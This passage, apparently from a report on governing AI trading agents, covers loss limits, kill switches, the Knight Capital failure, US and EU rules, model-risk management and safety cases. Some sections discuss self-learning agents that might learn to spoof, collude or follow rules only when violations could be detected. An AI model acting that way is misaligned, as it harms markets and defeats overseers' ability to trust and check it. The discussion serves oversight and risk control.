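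Tightening the daily limit would stop good agents too. Suppose a healthy agent earns an average of €50 a day and a faulty one loses an average of €50, both with a standard deviation of €100. If profits build up during the day like a random walk, the limit stops them this often:

| Daily loss limit | Healthy agent stopped | Faulty agent stopped |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 18% of days | 49% of days |
| €200 | 1.5% of days | 11% of days |
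| €300 | 0.05% of days | 1.1% of days |

With the €200 limit, the faulty agent trades for about nine days on average before it is first stopped. Loss limits are therefore a poor way to detect that a predictor has lost its accuracy, although they are good at preventing disasters.

EU law requires another control, an execution throttle, which works whether or not the strategy is losing money. It counts how often a strategy has run and switches the system off after a set number of runs, until a designated employee switches it back on. A throttle set at 50 round trips would stop the agent above after about eight minutes and losses of €100. It would also stop a profitable agent after 50 round trips, and an employee who gets used to resetting it may stop asking why it triggered.

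### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault. The fault did not involve a neural network or any other learned model. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight was preparing for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. From 27 July, its technicians installed new code in stages on the eight servers of its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

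Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. So when the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly while the eighth kept sending orders to fill customer orders that were already complete.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would probably not have detected the problem.

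Knight did have some safeguards and warnings.

| What Knight had | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| A cap on order prices, 9.5% from the best price | It did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 had |
| A $2 million position limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected | It had no automatic link to the system that sent orders |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It gave no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged in heavy trading |
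| 97 automatic emails before the opening, with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |

At that morning's average pace, Knight's positions would have passed the $2 million limit in less than a second. An automatic link between the limit and the router could have kept the loss small. Certain strategies in one of Knight's other trading groups already shut down automatically when they reached a loss limit.

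The router also had no control that compared the orders leaving it with those entering it. Such a control would have exposed the fault quickly. It is harder to build for an agent that acts on its own predictions, because there are no customer orders to compare its trades with. The nearest substitute is to compare its trading with its behaviour in testing. If it normally made 200 trades a day in testing, the firm could stop it at 1,000.

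Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, and its staff searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. They made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg there too. The SEC concluded that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The case over the 2012 losses was the first enforcement action under the US market access rule, and Knight paid $12 million to settle it (SEC, 2013).

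### What American and European rules require

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The rule covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including when customers send orders through them, so an asset manager's agent has to pass its broker's checks even if the manager has none. The broker must block orders that would exceed preset limits on total credit or capital. It must also block orders that appear to be duplicates or have an erroneous price or size, whether singly or over a short period, but it chooses the numerical limits for these checks itself.

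The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) goes into more detail.

| | US market access rule | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | No specific test of an algorithm; a review of the controls at least once a year | Tests away from the live system before deployment and before each substantial update; a yearly stress test at twice the recent peak in messages and trades |
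| Going live | No specific limits | Preset limits on instruments, orders, positions and exchanges |
| Monitoring | No set time for alerts | Real-time monitoring by the trader and an independent risk function, with alerts within five seconds |
| Stopping | Automatic blocks on erroneous orders and on those above capital limits | Automatic blocks, execution throttles and a "kill functionality" that can cancel all open orders at once |

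The American rule is broader than the table shows, because it also requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. The SEC relied on this general duty when it faulted Knight for installing code without adequate checks.

At Knight's average pace, a program could make about 7,400 trades and add $12 million of new positions in five seconds. If an employee then took a minute to react, the positions would grow by almost $150 million more. Only an automatic block can contain a fault that fast, although alerts help people understand it.

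### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Britain kept the EU regulation's requirements after leaving the EU. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran them on an internal server that blocked any order that breached a limit. Testing was weaker, and some firms' simulations lacked sophistication or covered too few market conditions. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for each control. The FCA required two firms to make formal commitments to improve, called attestations, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

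A 2024 review by ESMA and national regulators, prompted by a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading. However, ESMA described the firms' practices as "often divergent and not always robust".

Some of the faults listed in FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) resemble Knight's. Some brokers relied on several separate control systems without looking at their combined effect, or exempted certain types of order from price checks. Others set limits too high for their business, had no adequate procedures for restoring limits they had raised temporarily, or let an exchange set limits for them. FINRA doesn't say how many firms had each fault.

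### Testing a model that keeps changing

Pre-deployment tests suit code that stays the same between releases. A retrained network is in effect a new component, even if the program's code has not changed.

The EU regulation requires new tests after a "substantial update" but doesn't mention machine learning. ESMA's nonbinding briefing says that, as good practice, firms should consider testing again after changes such as retraining. A firm that retrains every night has an incentive to call each new version a minor change, because a substantial update needs approval from someone designated by senior management. Some of the ten British firms had no clearly documented definition of a material change.

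ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If each night's retraining changes a random 1% of predictions, about 45% of them will have changed at least once after 60 nights, even though each version is almost identical to the previous one. The firm should therefore compare each new version with the last one it fully tested, as well as with yesterday's.

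Retraining doesn't affect whether the agent communicates correctly with the exchange, so the conformance tests that check this don't need repeating. Tests of behaviour under stress do, and a firm can automate them by replaying a fixed set of turbulent days to every new version and recording its number of orders, losses and largest position. The FCA found that some firms ran simulations frequently and added new episodes of market stress as they happened.

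Passing such a test is limited evidence. If a version gets through 100 independent scenarios without a serious fault, the firm can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3%, and only for scenarios like those it tested. Replayed markets also don't react to the agent's orders. With nightly retraining, the firm will therefore always know less about the network than about the code around it, which makes hard limits more important.

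Even so, someone has to check that the limits still fit when the model changes. If a new version trades twice as often as the old one, a message limit may interrupt normal trading, and staff may then raise the limit too far. ESMA asks firms to consider the full range of possible trading signals when they set their controls, and it names signals from neural networks.

### The cost of stopping

A kill switch cancels open orders and stops new ones, but it doesn't sell what the agent already owns. The EU regulation defines it as covering only unexecuted orders, so it separately requires firms to have arrangements for managing open positions and to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

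Suppose the agent above reaches its €200 loss limit while holding 2,000 shares. In the deeper order book from the earlier example of ten agents selling together, selling all the shares at once costs €49 relative to the mid-price. If half of the waiting buyers at every price have withdrawn, it costs about €225, more than the loss that triggered the stop. Selling gradually costs less but takes time. If the share has a daily volatility of 2%, the owner typically gains or loses about €140 by holding the position for another hour.

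If the exchange has halted trading, the owner can't sell at all. A share that reopens 5% lower adds a loss of about €1,000, five times the loss limit. A more honest figure for the most the agent can lose is

largest loss = loss limit + largest position × largest price fall before a sale

or €200 + €20,000 × 5% = €1,200. This holds for any network, however bad its predictions, as long as the limits work and the price falls no more than assumed. It also shows why a loss limit without a position limit gives little protection.

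Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can create risk. An agent may buy one stock and sell a similar one short so that general market moves affect it little. If the kill switch acts between the two orders, the agent is left with only half of the trade and is exposed to those moves. The firm needs a person or a simple separate program that can close or hedge positions without using the predictor.

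When many firms stop trading at once, they create a problem for everyone else in the market. Suppose ten firms each supply a tenth of the waiting orders in a share. If a sudden fall triggers the loss limits of eight firms and they withdraw, only a fifth of the orders remain, and the next large sale will move the price about five times as far. Each firm acted prudently, but together they caused the kind of shortage of buyers that made the 2010 flash crash so severe. Varying the limits between firms would help, though no single firm has much reason to choose a looser limit to benefit the others.

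### Stopping the whole market

In the June 2026 speech described earlier, Breeden asked whether authorities need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading across the whole market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She also asked whether an agent's objectives could include public policy goals, and argued that having a person approve every action is unlikely to be realistic.

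Seers (2026) reported that the guardrails were under consideration, but in the speech they were a question for the Bank of England's simulation work to explore. According to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026), Breeden proposed no specific rules. Bruce reported that, in a letter published in April, the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI.

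The case for a market-wide stop is that it can interrupt a chain of automatic sales and give people time to look for bargains. The five-second pause in futures trading during the 2010 flash crash is encouraging, but it is a single example and did not end the disorder in individual shares.

A stop that traders can anticipate may also speed up a fall, because they hurry to sell before they are locked in. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that closed the whole market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market that day and again on 7 January, and regulators then suspended it. Many people blamed the rule for encouraging the selling, although share prices were already under pressure. An agent that learns from profit could likewise learn to sell early.

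A switch that stopped only AI agents would let everyone else keep trading, but the authorities would have to know which orders came from AI agents. EU firms must be able to trace each order to an algorithm, but the regulation doesn't require them to record whether that algorithm uses a neural network. The authorities would also have to decide within seconds that faulty models, rather than bad news, were causing prices to fall. Stopping all agents would also stop those that were buying, and a halt in one country could push the selling into related contracts elsewhere. A central switch would also be an attractive target for hackers.

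Breeden's wording allows measures that limit trading without stopping it. An exchange could temporarily lower every firm's message limit or maximum order size, which would slow a chain reaction and still let buyers enter the market. Building public goals into the agents would help less with the designs described here, because a trend predictor is trained only to match past prices. Any goal of market stability would have to go into the decision rule or the limits around it.

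## Who must understand the agent and answer for it

A hard limit can stop an agent even if nobody knows why it traded. Somebody still has to decide whether to switch it back on, whether to trust the next version, and what to tell a regulator who asks about a suspicious order. These decisions require some understanding of the network, which even its builders find hard to gain.

### How a trading firm explains its network

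Borch and Min (2022), in *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, studied how one trading firm tried to explain the deep neural network predictions it traded on. Tung, in *Comprehending machine learning explainability*, describes this as a longitudinal, qualitative study of a high-frequency trading firm, so the researchers followed how people worked over time and did not test explanation software.

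Borch and Min found that explaining the predictions involved an interaction between people and machine with anthropomorphic and technomorphic elements. An anthropomorphic account describes a machine in human terms, such as calling a network nervous, while a technomorphic one describes people in terms of machines. The researchers compare the relationship with companionship between species and call it human–machine companionship.

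Familiarity with an agent could help staff notice when it is behaving oddly, even if they don't understand how it works, just as dog owners can often tell when their dog is about to bark. But that familiarity comes mostly from ordinary days, so it may fail in a crash, when the firm needs it most. Regulators and other outsiders also have no way to check it.

One firm can't show how common this difficulty is, but larger interview studies describe it too. For *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*, Hansen and Borch (2021) drew on 182 interviews from late 2017 to late 2020, 45 of them with people who applied machine learning to trading, investment or risk management. They argue that a model can reduce uncertainty about the market while adding uncertainty about itself, because nobody can explain how it reaches its predictions. They borrow an older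 idea from organisation theory, that someone who receives a conclusion without the evidence has to judge it mainly by how far they trust its source. In an agent built on DeepLOB, the decision rule receives three probabilities instead of 4,000 numbers from the order book, and the person supervising the agent may see only the resulting trades.

*Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* (2022) used 213 interviews to compare trading systems that follow rules people wrote with systems that learn their own. Firms lacked insight into how and why some of the learning systems produced their trading rules. This worsens the principal-agent problem, in which people who delegate work cannot fully check it. A fund's investors depend on its manager, who depends on developers, who can't fully explain the network either.

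An agent's design determines how much of it people can understand. The University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026) introduces a book in which Borch describes firms building models that generate trading strategies themselves. At the Dutch firms in the AFM's 2022 sample, by contrast, people had hard-coded the agents' actions, so anyone with access to the code could read at least that part of the agent.

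### What an explanation of a single trade can show

Feature attribution is the usual technical way to explain a prediction. It splits the network's output among its inputs, often with a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members. The software replaces some inputs with typical values and records how the output changes. Here is an invented example with two inputs.

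| Real values given to the network | Probability of "up" |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.30 |
| Queue imbalance only | 0.50 |
| Recent trades only | 0.45 |
| Both inputs | 0.55 |

Adding the imbalance raises the probability by 0.20 if it is added first and by 0.10 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.15. The value for recent trades is the average of 0.15 and 0.05, or 0.10. The two values add up to the whole increase from 0.30 to 0.55.

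This can expose a badly trained network. If most of the credit goes to the price level, for example, the network may have learned to recognise individual shares. But the credit each input gets depends on which values count as typical. Suppose the typical values come from a busy morning, and the four probabilities become 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.55. The imbalance now gets 0.025 and recent trades get 0.125, so a different input gets the most credit even though the network and the trade are the same.

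Replacing some inputs and keeping others can also create an impossible order book, with a best bid above the best ask. The training data contained no such book, so the network's output for it means little. With 4,000 inputs, there are far too many combinations to test them all, so the software has to group inputs or use a sample of combinations.

Even a perfect attribution explains only what drove the network's prediction, not what is happening in the market. If a spoofer has placed a false order for 5,000 shares, the attribution will correctly attribute the prediction to the queue imbalance, as it would if the order were genuine. It also doesn't show whether the prediction was right.

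In the 2024 speech discussed earlier, Hall also warns that one simplified explanation can fit several models that differ in subtle ways. In the example above, any network that gives the same four probabilities gets the same attribution, even if adding a single share to the book would make one of them switch to "down".

A trade also depends on the decision rule, the agent's position and its limits. If the rule is fixed, a firm can explain exactly how these led to the trade, provided it logged the inputs, the network's version, the probabilities and the state of every limit. An investigator can then replay the decision to see whether a different version of the network or a different limit would have prevented the trade, though the replay won't show why the network produced those probabilities.

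### Model-risk management

Banks have long relied on models they can't fully trust, and their supervisors have developed practices, called model-risk management, to limit the harm from errors in a model and from misuse of a sound one. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) took effect in Britain in May 2024. The Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) changed one paragraph, about firms newly permitted to use internal models, but not the principles themselves.

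On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to report them and have enough standing in the firm to get them fixed.

The British authority expects validators to take no part in developing a model and to have no stake in its approval. For banks that use internal models to set their capital, it also expects separate reporting lines. The American guidance puts less weight on structure and more on how rigorous the review is. Either way, the validator of a trend predictor would look for the faults described in earlier sections, such as labels that use future prices or a backtest that ignores the spread.

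Documentation should let an independent expert understand the model and reproduce its results. For a neural network, that means keeping the training data, code, settings and random starting weights for every version. A firm that retrains nightly and keeps only the latest network can't meet this standard.

#### A simpler model for comparison

The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects firms, where practicable, to compare a model with an alternative, called a challenger, built on the same theory or a different one. For a trend predictor, a good challenger would be a short formula based on the imbalance between the best bid and ask. Lee found that this information alone gave a network most of its directional accuracy, so the firm should find out what its model's extra complexity adds.

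Suppose an agent makes 1,000 trades in a month. The formula would also have made 900 of them, and these earned an average of 0.4 basis points each. The other 100, which only the network recommended, lost an average of 1 basis point each, reducing the total gain from 360 basis points to 260. If profits per trade are independent and have a standard deviation of 5 basis points, the average over 100 trades has a standard error of 0.5, so a loss of 1 is probably not bad luck. Someone who reviewed all 1,000 trades together would have seen a profitable agent and missed the network's losses.

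#### Limits on use and review after changes

Under the British principles, firms should record a model's operating boundaries, meaning the range of data used to estimate it. A trading agent can automatically check whether current conditions fall within these boundaries. For example, it can stop opening positions if volatility rises above any level in the training data. Like the input monitors described earlier, this check would miss concept drift.

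Firms should retest a model after a material change, including changes that build up gradually in models that adapt by themselves. The test compares the model's outputs before and after the change with actual outcomes. If a firm retrains nightly, its validators can instead review the retraining procedure and its automated tests, and examine some versions in depth.

An autonomous agent also leaves a gap in the usual division of duties. The British principles distinguish a model's developer from its owner, who is accountable for its performance, and from its users, who rely on its output for decisions and must take its limitations into account. In a trading agent, the immediate user of the prediction is code. The person who writes the decision rule therefore has to build in the caution a human user would have applied, and the firm should assign that duty to a named person.

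### Which agents the rules cover

Much of this guidance does not apply to the firms most likely to run such agents. The British principles cover banks, building societies and certain large investment firms that have permission to use internal models for capital requirements. The American guidance is for banks, mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets. A proprietary high-frequency trading firm may fall outside both, although it must still follow the rules on algorithmic trading controls.

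The two also differ in force. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes the British principles as a live expectation "with enforcement bite". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the regulator of American national banks, says that ignoring the new guidance will not by itself draw criticism from supervisors. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk causes a breach of the law or an unsafe practice.

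The American guidance counts a small network that predicts prices as a model, but not simple rule-based software, so it may not cover a trading agent's decision rule. It also excludes generative and "agentic" AI, because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing, but it does not define "agentic". A language model that places orders is presumably excluded, while a small network joined to a fixed buying rule could be covered or excluded.

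Later in 2026, the OCC (2026) filled part of this gap with a framework for bank examiners. It covers generative and agentic systems, including those used in market activities, and calls them "Super Intelligence", a term that a presidential order of October 2026 applied to what earlier documents called AI. Its main idea, which suits trading agents well, is that controls should grow with the consequences of a failure and the authority people give the system, regardless of how technically sophisticated it is. In the framework's example, a simple rule-based agent with permission to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

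These rules may change again soon. The OCC has announced a request for information on banks' use of AI, and *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that banking regulators were doing more to contain AI risks.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds few requirements for trading agents. It places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, but trading is not on its list of high-risk uses. The financial uses on the list are judging people's creditworthiness and assessing risk and setting prices for their life and health insurance. The European Commission can add uses only within the areas already listed and only to protect health, safety or fundamental rights, so it could not add trading because of a danger to market stability alone.

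### Manipulation that nobody intended

American law requires proof of intent in spoofing cases. In the Coscia case, prosecutors had a programmer's testimony that his client had asked for a decoy. If developers used reinforcement learning to train an agent only to make a profit, and it started spoofing because that was profitable, prosecutors would have no such request to use as evidence.

Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl argue in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021) that self-learning agents could come to manipulate markets or collude independently of the people who built them. They also argue that opaque models undermine laws that depend on intent and causation. Under such laws, a court would have to find that somebody had a guilty state of mind and connect the harm to a human decision, perhaps the choice of a reward function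 months earlier.

The gap is narrower under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which defines much of manipulation by its effects, so an order that gives a false signal about demand can break the rules even if nobody meant it to. But the EU directive on criminal penalties concerns intentional manipulation. The gap also narrows if staff notice the pattern and leave the agent running, because a prosecutor can then point to a human choice. This creates a bad incentive, since a firm that never looks at its agent's cancellations is harder to accuse of intending them.

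Azzutti proposed three remedies for EU law in a later article, *AI Trading and the Limits of EU Law Enforcement in Deterring Market Manipulation* (2022). The first is a definition of manipulation centred on harm. This would remove the need to find intent, but it could also catch honest traders, as could a detector based only on an order's likely effect. The rule would therefore need a further test, such as whether the trader gains only if the order does *not* fill.

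The second remedy is liability in several layers, so that someone is still responsible when several parties are involved. The third is to let private "bounty hunters" help regulators find manipulation. They could search public order-book data for suspicious patterns, but such data usually don't identify the trader, so the regulator would still have to find out who sent the orders.

The opposing view is that firms' existing duties are enough. Hall notes that British regulators already hold trading managers to conduct requirements, so it is up to those managers to make sure their algorithms comply. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA plans no new AI rules and relies on existing ones, including those that make named senior managers accountable. Addleshaw Goddard adds that guidance on good and bad practice is expected around the end of 2026.

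The Knight Capital case is good evidence for this view. Nobody at Knight intended its 4 million mistaken trades, but the SEC penalised the firm for inadequate controls, which did not require showing intent. If an agent learned to spoof, a regulator could likewise ask whether the firm had tested for spoofing and watched for it.

That approach is weaker against learned collusion. If several agents have each become too cautious, every firm may have good controls and orders that look proper on their own. A duty to supervise one's own agent doesn't clearly forbid the resulting collusion. An effects-based rule would also be hard to apply, because no single order misleads anyone.

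### The manager who chose the complex model

Besides pointing to existing rules, Hall argues that a manager who uses a highly complex trading model has chosen it over a simpler one. If the model then behaves differently from its simplified explanation and causes harm, Hall says, "that difference is the manager's responsibility". An attribution that looked reasonable therefore doesn't excuse the manager, who must understand the model more deeply than any such summary allows.

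This argument is attractive because nobody has to decide what a network "intended". A person chose the model on a particular date, and there are usually records of the decision. The argument also puts the burden on the person who expects to profit from the model's complexity and is best placed to reject it. The challenger model makes the argument practical to apply, because the manager has to justify the choice only for the trades on which the two models disagree.

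But making managers responsible does not make them able to understand a network, and the interview studies suggest that some can't. Naming them as responsible may also deter them less than it appears to. The firm, its clients or the market bear most of the damage from a bad year, so managers may gain more from a good year than they lose from a bad one.

A comparison with a simpler model can also mislead, because simple programs can be unsafe too. The program that sold futures so fast in 2010 followed a simple rule, and Knight's fault was in ordinary code. A manager who picks a readable model still has to show that it is safe. Hall was expressing a personal view in a speech, so a court or regulator might ask only whether the manager took reasonable steps.

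If an agent learns its own actions, Hall also suggests training it to follow the regulators' rule book. The idea was inspired by the AI company Anthropic's method of training a model on a written "constitution". Firms would have to repeat the training so that the model did not forget the rules, and test whether it complied only when violations might be detected. A network that only predicts prices has nothing to learn from a rule book, so the firm has to put the rules into the code that sends the orders.

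### A safety case for a trading agent

A manager who must answer for an agent needs a way to explain why it is safe enough to run. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil use a safety case, which is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. It starts with an overall claim, divides that into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each.

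The sketch below is an illustration, not a regulator-approved template. It uses the invented agent from the previous section, with its daily loss limit of €200 and position limit of 2,000 shares. The overall claim is that the agent may trade one liquid share during normal hours without causing unacceptable losses, disrupting the market or breaking conduct rules.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
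|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent loses at most €1,200 a day, whatever the network predicts | Proof or thorough tests of the limit code; records of past price jumps | An order that bypasses the limits, or a fall of more than 5% before the agent can sell |
| 2. The firm knows the predictor's current error rates | Recent predictions on new data, checked by independent validators, with calm and volatile hours kept apart | Market conditions missing from the data |
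| 3. At those error rates, the decision rule earns more than it costs | A joint calculation for predictor and rule; small live trades | Orders that fill mainly when the prediction is wrong |
| 4. The firm notices a lasting fall in accuracy before it has lost €2,000 | Replays of past market changes with the monitor running | A decline too slow for the monitor |
| 5. The agent's orders do not mislead or disrupt the market | Cancellation and fill statistics; measured price impact; a compliance review | A pattern that appears only in rare conditions |
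| 6. A named person can stop the agent and close its positions | Timed drills, including one during a system failure | A trading halt, or staff changes since the last drill |

This layout shows which claims depend on each other. Claim 3 fails if claim 2 does, so a change in the market can invalidate both at once. Claim 1 would still hold, because it does not rely on the predictor. Claim 4 converts a statistical delay into a sum of money. By the earlier estimate for Microsoft shares, detecting a five-point fall takes about six weeks. An agent that loses €50 per trading day would lose €1,500 in that time, which is within the €2,000 allowed.

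It also shows how doubts add up. If the firm were 95% sure of each claim and the claims were independent, it could be only about 74% sure that all six were true. A reviewer should therefore look for the weakest claim rather than judge the case by the amount of evidence. The weakest will often be the fifth, because a firm can test only for the forms of manipulation it knows about, and an agent might learn others. A fixed decision rule makes this claim much easier to support.

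Safety cases can fail badly when their writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that its safety case was full of errors and that most of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. Years of steady profit could lead a trading firm to make the same assumption about its agent. Somebody without a stake in the agent's profits should therefore try to disprove each claim in the safety case before the responsible manager signs it.

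The manager's signature also has to expire. Retraining the network invalidates the evidence for claims 2 and 3, but the loss-limit tests and stopping drills remain valid. Until the firm has new evidence for those two claims, it can run the new version with a much smaller position limit. Cutting the limit from 2,000 shares to 200 reduces the largest daily loss in claim 1 from €1,200 to about €300.
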